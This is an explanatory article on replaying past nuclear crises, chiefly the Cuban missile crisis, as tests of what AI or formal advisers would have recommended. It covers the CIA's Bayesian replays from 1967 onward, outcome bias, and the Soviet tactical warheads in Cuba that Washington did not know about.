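# Replaying the Cuban missile crisis and other past crises as tests of AI advice

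## What it means to replay a crisis with an AI adviser

In a replay, analysts work out what a formal method, a computer program or an AI model would have advised leaders in a past nuclear crisis, using only what people knew at a given moment. They have done this since the 1960s, and have lately begun using AI models. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The others are the Middle East war of 1973 and the Soviet false alarm and war scare of 1983. "Adviser" here means any such method, program or model that turns information into a warning, an interpretation or a recommendation for a leader.

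Replaying the Cuban missile crisis with an AI adviser means asking, for example, what the AI would have told President John F. Kennedy on the morning of 16 October 1962. Kennedy had learned at 8:45 that a U-2 spy plane had photographed missile sites in Cuba, and he called his main advisers together for 11:45. According to the JFK Library's transcript, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, proposed that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational, because a surviving missile might be launched at the United States. If the Americans saw a warhead on the site and knew that the launcher could fire it, McNamara said, "I would strongly urge against the air attack".

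A program that followed that rule would need only one input, whether the missiles were operational. It would rule out the strike if they were and keep it as an option if they were not yet. Nobody in the room could say which was true. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, kept a note of the meeting, which survives as the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*. According to the note, the briefing officer told Kennedy that it was difficult to say whether any of the missiles were operational. The program would therefore have needed a probability, and somebody would have had to choose one. McNamara offered a clue when he said that he saw no security guards at the site and so found it hard to believe that the Soviets stored warheads there. That remark is in Taylor's note, but the published excerpt of the tape skips seven and a half pages of talk about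 the photographs and doesn't include it, so a replay built from the excerpt alone would leave it out.

Kennedy's information set is everything he had, or could have been shown, at the moment of decision. Including what he could have been shown widens the set a good deal. Senator Kenneth Keating told the Senate on 10 October that work had begun on at least half a dozen launching sites in Cuba, so an adviser that followed Senate speeches would have had that claim six days before Kennedy's meeting. Information sets also differ between officials in the same crisis. In October 1973 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, privately let Israel run past a ceasefire deadline. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, did not know this, according to the Defense Department's official history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. Two days later both men had to interpret an angry Soviet letter about the broken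 ceasefire. An AI adviser working from Schlesinger's papers would have lacked one of the best explanations for the anger.

An AI adviser's advice also depends on the doctrine it learns. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* imagines an AI system trained on the official thinking of 1962. By that thinking, the "cautious" course was to destroy the missiles before they were ready, because no sensor could prove that there were no warheads in Cuba. The commentary contrasts such a machine with Kennedy, whose instincts it says ran the other way. But on the morning of 16 October, Kennedy told the meeting, "We're certainly going to do number one," meaning an air strike on the missiles. A replay has to specify the exact date, because the machine and the president might well agree on that morning but would disagree on 22 October.

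Some exercises resemble replays but test something else. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, in charge of two invented nuclear powers inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. Because the exercise doesn't return to a real moment, there is no information set to rebuild. *From Script to Stage* (2025) had language-model agents act out the thirteen days of the real crisis, but it measured imitation, scoring the agents on how closely their actions and the final outcome matched history. A high score would show good advice only if the historical leaders chose well, and a model that has read histories of the crisis may simply remember what they did. This problem, later knowledge entering a replay, is known as leakage.

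### Three jobs for an adviser

Advisers can warn that something is coming, interpret what the other side is doing, or choose a response. These jobs require different evidence, and a machine that does one well may be poor at another.

Warning is the easiest part of an adviser's job to check, since the event either happens or does not. On 3 October 1973 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged Syrian and Egyptian military movements "coincidental and not designed to lead to major hostilities". Egypt and Syria attacked Israel three days later. But one miss proves little, and a fair test would also count false alarms.

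Interpretations take longer to check, because the evidence is in the other side's archives. On 16 October, Kennedy asked why the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba. Taylor thought they were making up for their weakness in long-range missiles. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suspected a connection with Berlin, the divided city over which the two powers had clashed the year before. According to Morgan's (2023) review, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, historians have since all but abandoned the Berlin theory and now rank the missile balance and the defence of Cuba as the main motives. It took decades and some Soviet documents to show that Taylor's answer had held up better than Rusk's.

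The choice of a response is even harder to judge, because judging it involves counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the past had been different. One example is "Had Kennedy bombed the sites on 20 October, Soviet troops would have fired back." Archives can make such a claim more or less believable, but they hold no record of the event because it never took place.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

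Suppose a bag holds 90 white balls and 10 black ones, and a player may draw one without looking. A white ball pays $100 and a black ball costs $2,000. The average result of a draw is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $2,000, a loss of $110, so a player who knows the contents and wants to come out ahead on average should refuse. Yet nine in ten of those who play anyway will win $100, despite having made a bad decision. An adviser that told them to refuse was right, even though most of them would have missed out on $100 by following its advice.

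If the bag has a label that reads "99 white, 1 black", and the player has good reason to trust it, the expected gain per draw is 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $2,000, or $79, so playing is the sound choice. Years later, somebody empties the bag and counts ten black balls. The player still decided well on the information available, but the bet was much worse than the player believed. The first point is about the quality of the advice, and the second is about how much danger there was. The extra black balls count against the player only if looking inside the bag was possible at the time and worth the trouble.

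In 1962, Kennedy's advisers did not know that Cuba held Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, which were meant for use against forces on or near a battlefield. They also did not know that B-59, a Soviet submarine nearby, carried a nuclear torpedo.

People find it hard to keep the two questions apart. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to volunteers, along with the results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each choice. The volunteers understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still thought better of a decision when it ended well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a later repeat of one of their experiments, gives the proper standard, which is to judge a decision only by the information the decision-maker had at the time. Hindsight bias, the tendency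 to find a known outcome more predictable than it was, is a separate error that often accompanies outcome bias.

That standard matters a great deal for nuclear crises, because all the ones we can replay ended without nuclear war. Good decisions would usually produce that ending, but so would a reckless bet nine times in ten, if its odds were those of the first bag. Morgan traces a corresponding change in how historians describe 1962, from an American victory won through brilliant crisis management to a dangerous draw that owed something to luck, although the missiles left Cuba in both versions.

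### The three crises

**Cuba, October 1962.** In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter an American invasion. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. At a meeting on 16 October, President Kennedy and his brother Robert, the attorney general, went through the military options: a strike on the missile bases alone, a wider strike that included airfields and anti-aircraft sites, a strike combined with a naval blockade, and an invasion. The Joint Chiefs agreed that day that they would rather do nothing than strike the missile bases alone, according to the notes in the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Kennedy had to get the missiles out without starting a war, and on 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" of the island.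 The State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* says he chose that word because a blockade would have assumed a state of war. American forces went to DEFCON 3 and then DEFCON 2, on a readiness scale that runs from 5 (normal) to 1 (war). On 26 October Khrushchev wrote offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second message the next day also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and that same day a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. Kennedy accepted the first offer in writing, while his brother privately gave the Soviet ambassador an assurance about the missiles in Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

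The men who argued over these choices became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. They had been meeting for almost a week when Kennedy (1962) formally established the group on 22 October in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*. He made himself chair and named twelve other regular members, including the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense, the director of central intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The group was to meet at ten every morning in the Cabinet Room. Plotkin (2011), an archivist at the Kennedy Library, reports that another fifty-nine people eventually received clearance to attend. A replay of 1962 in effect adds an AI adviser to these meetings, and analysts can use the surviving tapes to compare its advice with what the others said.

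**The Middle East, October 1973.** At two in the afternoon on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. American and Israeli intelligence had seen both armies mobilise but had mostly concluded that they would not fight. Israel recovered, and by 24 October its forces were tightening their encirclement of Egypt's Third Army despite a United Nations ceasefire. At 9:35 that evening in Washington, the Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev warned that Moscow might have to consider acting alone if the Americans would not join in enforcing the ceasefire. President Richard Nixon, whose presidency was failing because of the Watergate scandal, was asleep, and the White House chief of staff told Kissinger not to wake him. Seven officials met at about 10:40 to decide whether Brezhnev meant it and how to reply. At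 11:41 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. The tension eased on 25 October, when the Security Council adopted a new ceasefire resolution.

**The Soviet Union and NATO, autumn 1983.** The third case consists of two separate events. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had fired five missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He had minutes to decide whether the attack was real, and he correctly judged it a false alarm. The second event was Able Archer 83, NATO's annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, which used message formats that had changed substantially since earlier years. A British report reprinted by the National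 Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, dates the exercise to 2–11 November. Soviet air forces in Central Europe went onto an unusually high alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, had to decide whether to recommend a matching American alert, and he advised against it.

### Why analysts return to these crises

The first reason to replay these crises is that they have good records. *From Script to Stage* chose Cuba for its plentiful data and its clear timeline with identifiable decision points. Kennedy's secret taping system recorded the arguments as people made them, and for 1973 the State Department's *Sources for the Foreign Relations Series* lists the transcripts of Kissinger's telephone calls among the most important collections. Without such records, nobody could tell what belonged in the information set and what people learned a week later.

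The stakes are another reason. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, estimates that in October 1962 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and could have launched some 3,000 in a first exchange, while the Soviet Union had about 3,000 and could have launched some 250. When a war could be that destructive, raising its chance from one in a hundred to one in ten matters more than almost anything else an adviser might get right.

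Important facts about these crises also stayed secret for decades, which makes the crises useful as tests. An analyst can give the adviser the information leaders had at the time, record its advice, and only then introduce what they did not know. The Soviet tactical weapons became known through conferences of surviving participants that began in the late 1980s. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) found that almost all the minutes of Washington's crisis committee from 1973 were still classified after thirty years. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that Able Archer might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger"; the National Security Archive (2015) spent twelve years getting that report released, and historians still disagree about how close the danger was. Published records can also be withdrawn. In 2025 the State Department removed fifteen pages on Able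 Archer, including Perroots's own account of the alert, from its published official history without public notice.

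## The CIA's 1967 replay: could probability theory have predicted the missiles?

On 19 September 1962, twenty-five days before a U-2 photographed the missile sites in Cuba, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on the Soviet weapons arriving there, Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The agencies believed that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought the Soviets might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. They granted that missiles able to reach deep into the United States would bring a considerable military advantage, but they rated a submarine base as more likely and judged either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". An offensive base, they reasoned, might provoke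 an American attack and so bring down the government that Moscow was trying to save.

John McCone, the head of the CIA, disagreed. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) recounts that he told a National Security Council group on 10 August that the Soviets would risk installing offensive missiles. He held to that view although his senior analysts opposed him and the first photographs showed no such weapons, and he argued for it by telegram from his honeymoon in France. He was right, but some participants remembered his arguments as unconvincing, and Smith quotes a scholarly study that found no general lesson in his dissent.

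Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA board responsible for the estimate, gave its fullest defence in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He admitted that the board "came down on the wrong side" but denied that it had ignored evidence. Observers had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months to 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that pointed to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the board had relied on precedent, and the Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," Kent wrote. He saw a kind of vindication in the outcome, since the Americans reacted as the board had expected and Khrushchev had to back down.

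Smith replies that this reasoning rested on the untested assumption that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro. The drafters also seem to have overlooked that Khrushchev might have expected the missiles, once operational, to deter an American attack. A later head of the CIA's analysts sided with Kent. Zegart (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis as Intelligence Failure*, argues that there was a stunning failure of warning and that scholars have played it down since the 1960s.

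Kent saw no better method, unless his board handed its work to "the 'programmer' and his computer" or to a medicine man. Three years later, in the summer of 1967, his colleagues in the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tried something close to the computer option. They built a mathematical model of how an analyst should weigh evidence and ran the evidence from 1962 through it. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* described the result that autumn.

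The idea came from psychologists at the University of Michigan, who had found that people draw overly weak conclusions from a body of evidence even when they can judge each piece of it. In one experiment, volunteers read a series of events and estimated how much more likely each would be if war was imminent than if peace would last. When these estimates together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the volunteers typically put the odds at about 2 to 1. If American analysts were equally cautious in 1962, the evidence for missiles might have been stronger than anyone realised.

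### The formula

The model used Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Zlotnick wrote it in terms of odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on one hypothesis over another before considering the next piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

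Zlotnick explained the rule with two boxes of poker chips. One is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue, and the other is the reverse. A gambler has one of the boxes but doesn't know which, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Drawing a red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red box by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Drawing a blue chip divides them by 1.5, so each blue cancels one red. After 12 reds and 8 blues, there are four extra reds, and the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. After 56 reds and 44 blues, there are twelve extra reds, and the odds are about 130 to 1. Few people would offer 130 to 1 on a split of 56 to 44, and the model was supposed to correct that kind of hesitation.

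Unlike poker chips, intelligence reports can be false. The CIA's analysts therefore gave each piece of evidence a reliability rating, their estimate of the probability that it was accurate, and used it as an exponent:

revised odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^reliability

Evidence with a reliability of 1 has its full weight. At a reliability of 0, the ratio becomes 1 and the odds don't change. Zlotnick noted that this version of the formula suits reports with no fact behind them, such as fabrications. He left out the more complicated formula needed when a source mistakes one event for another.

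The exponent also reduces the effect of strong reports. If its reliability is 0.5, a report that would be 100 times more likely if missiles were coming multiplies the odds by only 10. An analyst who instead averaged the two cases, a ratio of 100 if the report is sound and 1 if it is worthless, would get about 50. The two methods give nearly the same answer for weak evidence, but a single plausible sighting of a missile could have raised the odds five times as much with averaging.

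### Two pieces of evidence from 1962

The replay compared two hypotheses: that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba, and that it would not, despite the sharp increase in military aid in the summer of 1962. The analysts set the odds for January 1962 at 10 to 1 against missiles. The Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles to another country. Agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba before 1962, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them.

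The analysts then sorted the evidence that had appeared since January into units and rated each one as someone might have in mid-September. Zlotnick published two of these units in full.

The first concerned friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union. In March Castro's government had ousted a veteran Communist, Aníbal Escalante, from the party leadership, and Soviet press commentary hinted that Moscow was unhappy about it. In June a usually reliable source in Paris reported that Castro wanted to stay independent of the "men of Moscow". Castro's brother Raúl, the armed forces minister, visited Moscow in July and left without ceremony or a final communiqué, as if he had failed to get what he wanted. Such quarrels seemed slightly less likely if the Soviets were about to trust Cuba with strategic missiles. The analysts set the likelihood ratio at 1 to 1.2 and the reliability at 0.8:

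(1 ÷ 1.2)^0.8 ≈ 0.86

The second unit was a set of hints that Cuba would soon have new military capabilities. According to a Cuban businessman, army officers felt that the main danger of invasion would be over by September. Another report quoted a Cuban, Che Guevara by one account, who called the NATO countries a belt of bases around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be "the buckle in this belt". The remark fitted missile bases better than it fitted ordinary military aid, but the reports might not be accurate. The analysts chose a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of 0.5:

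1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22

Together, the two units multiply the odds of missiles by 0.86 × 1.22, or about 1.06. Odds of 10 to 1 against missiles become about 9.4 to 1 against.

The analysts may have misread Raúl Castro's visit. Khrushchev and Fidel Castro secretly agreed on the missiles that July, and a quiet departure fits a secret deal at least as well as a quarrel. Nobody in Washington knew about the agreement, but an analyst could still have asked whether two governments with something to hide would have held a ceremony. A ratio of 1 to 1 would have been defensible, and the same two units would then have brought the odds to about 8 to 1 against.

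### From 10 to 1 against to even money

With all the evidence included, the probability of missiles was 25 per cent in mid-September. It had risen to 50 per cent by the end of the first week of October, about a week before a U-2 flight found the missile sites.

The odds on missiles had therefore risen by a factor of 3.3 in the first eight and a half months of the year and by a factor of 3 in the next three weeks. The two published units explain almost none of the first increase, so the unpublished ones must have multiplied the odds by about 3.1 before mid-September. Zlotnick did not list the evidence behind the October increase either, but Kent's account suggests some of it. Observers' reports suggesting offensive weapons began to arrive shortly after mid-September, and analysts also obtained a photograph of a Soviet ship carrying crated Il-28 light bombers, a type that Moscow had earlier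 withheld from Cuba.

The final odds depend heavily on the starting odds. The table applies the same evidence to three different starting odds. The CIA used only one of them, 10 to 1.

| Odds in January 1962 | Mid-September | End of first week of October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 against (25%) | About even (53%) | 3.3 to 1 in favour (77%) |
| 10 to 1 against (9%) | 3 to 1 against (25%) | Even (50%) |
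| 100 to 1 against (1%) | 30 to 1 against (3%) | 10 to 1 against (9%) |

An analyst who started at 100 to 1 against the Soviets putting missiles in Cuba would have rated them no more likely in October than the CIA's replay did in January. Starting odds of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 are both defensible, because there were no earlier cases from which to calculate them. The lack of a Soviet precedent is a reason for long odds, but it doesn't determine how long they should be.

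Zlotnick concluded that the replay supported the published estimate, and on his figures it did. At 3 to 1 against, missiles were still unlikely, so an analyst who had weighed the evidence perfectly could have endorsed the estimate on 19 September. But "unlikely" can describe either a 9 or a 25 per cent chance, so readers of the estimate could not have learned that the risk had nearly tripled since January. The rise is also a more reliable finding than the odds themselves, because the evidence multiplies the odds by ten in every row of the table. Zlotnick suggested that when the starting odds are mostly intuition, perhaps the best an analyst can do is report how far the evidence has moved them.

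Kent's board could easily miss such a movement because it revised an estimate only when firm new evidence showed a significant departure from what it had said before. Kent thought the early October reports justified softer wording and a sentence or two about a new uncertainty. A change from one chance in four to one in two would have justified a bigger revision. The board's rule works well enough for a single dramatic report, but three modest reports that each multiply the odds by 1.44 would together triple them, even if none looked significant alone.

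The replay did not address whether a one-in-four chance of missiles justified an alarm. By a simple calculation, an analyst facing odds of 3 to 1 against should sound the alarm if missing the missiles would be more than three times as bad as a false alarm. At 30 to 1 against, missing them would have to be more than thirty times as bad. Kent worried about false alarms because leaders who hear too many stop listening. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a much later study that returns to Pearl Harbor, models this choice. The analyst can alert the leader now or wait for more signals, and the model accounts for the lead time needed to respond.

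A more serious doubt about the replay's trend is that the analysts of 1967 knew the missiles had come. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper he gave in 1970, Zlotnick wrote that the ratios in a replay must honestly reflect how analysts read the evidence at the time. Nothing in the method enforces that honesty, and small errors from hindsight compound. If the replay used ten fully reliable units of evidence, ratios that were each 13 per cent too high would turn odds of 10 to 1 against into 3 to 1 against.

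### Trouble with the evidence

The massive American effort to collect intelligence on Cuba produced surprisingly few units of evidence. If Zlotnick's analysts had counted every report separately, a minor event that many people reported would have outweighed an important one that few people saw. They therefore treated several reports of the same event as one unit and let the number of reports affect only its reliability rating. Successive photographs of the same anti-aircraft site counted once, as did repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme. This was sensible, but it left little evidence to outweigh the starting odds. Bringing odds of 10 to 1 against down to even would take twelve independent units as strong as the "buckle" remark, and starting from 100 to 1 would take twenty-three.

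Refugees' reports of missiles raised a different problem. An analyst who thinks the Soviets would never send missiles to Cuba will rate a refugee's report of one as unreliable, so the report will hardly change the belief it should be testing. Zlotnick pointed out that throwing out all such reports would be no better, because a hundred of them would then count no more than one. He proposed that analysts stop asking whether a refugee was telling the truth and ask how much more likely such stories would be to appear if missiles were on the way than if they were not. By that standard, the stories alone meant little in 1962, since more than 200 unconfirmed ones had already come in, though a sudden increase might have meant more.

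Evidence can also become less reliable over time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them would have had to allow for the possibility that they had changed their minds by October. The formula has no term for this, so the assurance keeps its full weight unless the analyst goes back and reduces the old ratio.

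President Kennedy's own warnings were even harder to fit into the formula. He said publicly several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied the formula mechanically would reason that a president is more likely to give such warnings if missiles are coming, and would raise the odds. But Kennedy presumably meant to deter the Soviets, so his warnings should, if anything, have lowered the odds. The formula is easiest to apply to evidence that results from Soviet policy, as symptoms result from a disease, but Kennedy's warnings may have influenced that policy.

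Zlotnick's remedy was to have the analyst imagine that the odds had been even before the warning and say what they would be after it. If the answer is 2 to 1 against missiles, the likelihood ratio is one half. The mathematics is sound, but the analyst is now judging directly whether the Soviets will send missiles, which the method was meant to make unnecessary after the first step.

Zlotnick also described how evidence can become less informative as a crisis peaks. Suppose a large country has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, the analyst has already concluded that the large country will either invade or use every form of pressure short of invasion, and troop movements are about equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the troops hardly change the odds, even though in hindsight they look like clear proof of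 a coming invasion. American analysts explained away Egyptian and Syrian troop movements in a similar way in October 1973.

Conventional analysis has all these problems too, as Zlotnick said, and the formula at least makes them visible. He wanted analysts to run the evidence through it several times with different ratios and reliabilities, and to rethink the question if a reasonable set of figures gave an answer that contradicted their own. He never wanted the formula to replace analysts.

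### Korea, and crises that had not happened yet

The CIA's second replay, in 1968, tested whether an analyst could have foreseen China's 1950 intervention in the Korean War. The blog post *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (sewardlee337, 2020) summarises the declassified report. The replay used three hypotheses: China would send more than 100,000 troops into full combat, intervene on a smaller scale, or send no combat troops. Its designers gave these starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively for 15 September 1950, by converting the wording of intelligence reports from the time into numbers. "Probably", for example, counted as 0.7. By mid-November the probability of large-scale intervention had reached 0.75.

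That is a change in odds from 9 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour. The evidence multiplied the odds by 27 in two months, whereas in the Cuban replay it multiplied them by ten in nine months. Even a sceptic who started at 100 to 1 against would have ended at less than 4 to 1 against. But censors blacked out most of the evidence before releasing the report, so outsiders can't check the ratios. This replay's designers also knew the outcome.

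The CIA's analysts in 1950 had been far less alarmed. In an estimate from that autumn, reprinted by Teaching American History, they called full-scale Chinese intervention "not probable in 1950". When the CIA reviewed its reporting in 1955, it linked the mistake to three occasions when China had stayed out: the American landing at Inchon in September, the United Nations crossing into North Korea in October and the arrival of UN troops at the Chinese border on 1 November. After that, the agency seemed to assume that China would stay out altogether. Each occasion was some evidence against intervention, but an analyst using the formula would have had to state how strong it was and weigh it against all the evidence for intervention.

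To avoid hindsight, the CIA also tested the method on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. The first such test that it published in detail began in August 1969, when several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. According to Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, the agency asked six senior analysts from six offices for the probability of a September attack aimed at China's young nuclear programme. Their answers ranged from 0.20 to 0.85. Every week the analysts gave a new overall judgement. They also estimated how probable each event on a shared list, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reservists, would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these estimates into a second series of probabilities for each analyst.

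The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, and so closer to the truth. This is weak support for the formula, because anyone who answered "zero" every week would have been more accurate than both. For the sixth analyst, who had started at 0.85, the formula made the forecast worse.

Fisk valued the formula because it recorded how each analyst had weighed the evidence, though he did not claim that it forecast better. Before the test, the analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and they had no record to settle the matter. Afterwards anyone could see, for example, that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing that September as irrelevant while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

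Later tests had the same difficulty. From late 1973 to June 1974 the CIA issued weekly probabilities of a major North Vietnamese offensive. The offensive did not come in that period, and the CIA (1974) admitted in its critique that it could not say whether the method would have given early warning. It did record that the analysts' instincts lagged one or two weeks behind the calculated figures before most analysts accepted the lower numbers. It also noted that intelligence officers, like journalists, report unusual events and seldom report that nothing has happened, so in a quiet week the analysts had nothing to rate and their probabilities did not change.

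Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the Middle East test, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. A group of analysts weighed four possibilities for the next 30 days: an attack by Syria, an attack by Israel, an Egyptian break with the disengagement agreement, or no major hostilities. At the start, most put the chance of no major hostilities between 0.7 and 0.95. As evidence aged, they dropped old items and recalculated from a recent period. For quiet weeks, they rated how likely it was that only the listed events would occur. They stopped rating reliability separately and let each analyst's probabilities reflect how much he or she trusted an item. When the organisers put names on the charts, a few analysts adjusted their figures to get the result they wanted, so the organisers removed the names.

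Schweitzer concluded that the method had successfully predicted "non-events", and had moved towards those predictions sooner than the analysts' intuition did. He also warned against ever entering a probability of zero, because no later evidence can raise it. The formula would not have helped an analyst who literally "could not believe" that Khrushchev would send the missiles.

The Middle East reports were at least three days old when they reached their readers, and Schweitzer thought the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis. In October 1962, Kennedy announced the quarantine six days after learning of the missiles. In 1974, the CIA's reviewers hoped an interactive computer program would speed up the procedure, but they expected the analysts best able to supply its figures to be busy with the crisis.

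## Facts hidden in October 1962: tactical warheads, submarine B-59 and the Turkey deal

Even a faster program would have lacked some of the most important figures in October 1962, because nobody in Washington knew about the Soviet tactical warheads in Cuba or the nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59. A few American officials did know about Kennedy's promise to take American missiles out of Turkey, but they kept it from their colleagues and the public. The warheads matter most for advice about invading Cuba, and the torpedo for advice about running the quarantine. The promise mainly affects what later advisers could learn from the crisis.

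### The tactical warheads

The Soviet General Staff included tactical nuclear weapons in the plan for Cuba that it presented to the country's leaders on 24 May 1962. The National Security Archive (2013) has published that plan in English, along with many of the later orders. The plan provided for 80 warheads for FKR cruise missiles, which had a range of 111 miles. In September Khrushchev added six nuclear bombs for Il-28 light bombers and 12 warheads for the Luna, a short-range rocket that NATO called the Frog. He turned down a proposal to also send 18 nuclear Scud missiles.

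| Weapon | Tactical warheads | What American intelligence made of it |
|---|---|---|
| FKR cruise missile | 80 | Mistook it for the Sopka, a coastal defence missile with a conventional warhead |
| Luna (Frog) rocket | 12 | Spotted it in photographs from 25 October, but discounted nuclear warheads |
| Il-28 bomber | 6 | Photographed the aircraft, but never detected the bombs |

That makes 98 warheads. Morgan counts 104 because he includes six for the Sopka. He also reports that Soviet troops placed three FKR missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, each with a 14-kiloton warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

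Morgan links the September additions to Kennedy's public warning of 4 September against offensive weapons in Cuba. Khrushchev read it on holiday and responded by strengthening his force. An analyst using the CIA's formula would probably have taken the same warning as a reason to expect fewer Soviet weapons.

Some of the warheads had not yet reached Cuba when Kennedy first met his advisers on 16 October. One ship had delivered the first load on 4 October. A second, the *Aleksandrovsk*, arrived after Kennedy announced the quarantine, and troops unloaded its tactical warheads on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October. An invasion force would therefore have faced more nuclear weapons at the end of the month than in the middle, so a replay that tests advice against the facts needs to use the warheads in Cuba on the date being replayed.

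American estimates of Soviet troop numbers were wrong too. The Archive puts the Soviet force at almost 43,000. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) gives 40,000 and reports that the CIA still assumed there were no more than a couple of thousand when the crisis began. The American plan was to bomb for six days and then land more than 90,000 soldiers. An adviser who believed the CIA's figure would have expected the invaders to fight mostly Cubans. In fact, the bombing and landings would have killed many Soviet soldiers, making it much harder for Khrushchev to accept defeat quietly.

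### Who could have fired them

Moscow kept tight control of the long-range missiles. As far as the Archive can tell, commanders in Cuba could not physically launch them without codes from Moscow. They could physically launch the tactical weapons, but historians still argue over whether they had permission.

On 8 September 1962 the Soviet General Staff drafted an order that would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally before they left for Cuba. On 27 October 1962 Malinovsky cabled Pliyev and strictly forbade him to use the weapons without an order from Moscow.

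The Archive's editors see the ban as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would have had little reason to forbid something its commanders already thought forbidden. They conclude that Soviet forces would almost certainly have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing. That conclusion is too strong, because the cable also shows that Khrushchev did not want anyone to use these weapons, and Pliyev would have had it before any American troops came ashore.

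Soviet officers disobeyed a similar order on the same day, which is the best reason to doubt that the ban would have held. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to shoot down U-2s. When an anti-aircraft crew tracked one over eastern Cuba on 27 October, nobody could reach Pliyev, and his subordinates approved the shot. Nothing mechanical would have stopped them from doing the same with an FKR. Its warhead had no security devices, according to Morgan, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched the missile.

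Statements by General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, support both views. He later wrote that the Soviets were outnumbered ten to one in conventional arms and could have repelled a massive assault only with tactical nuclear weapons. But the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) also quotes him as saying that using them would be "the beginning of the end" and that only madmen could unleash a nuclear war.

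Americans first heard about these weapons from Gribkov, at a conference in Havana in January 1992. Thomas Blanton, in an essay for the Cold War International History Project (2024), describes how McNamara interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly. Some scholars of Soviet command did not believe Gribkov. Documents that emerged later showed that the plans had included even more tactical weapons than he described.

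### What Washington could have suspected

American intelligence detected no nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis. Officials still assumed that warheads for the long-range missiles had arrived, but they largely ignored the possibility of tactical warheads for short-range weapons.

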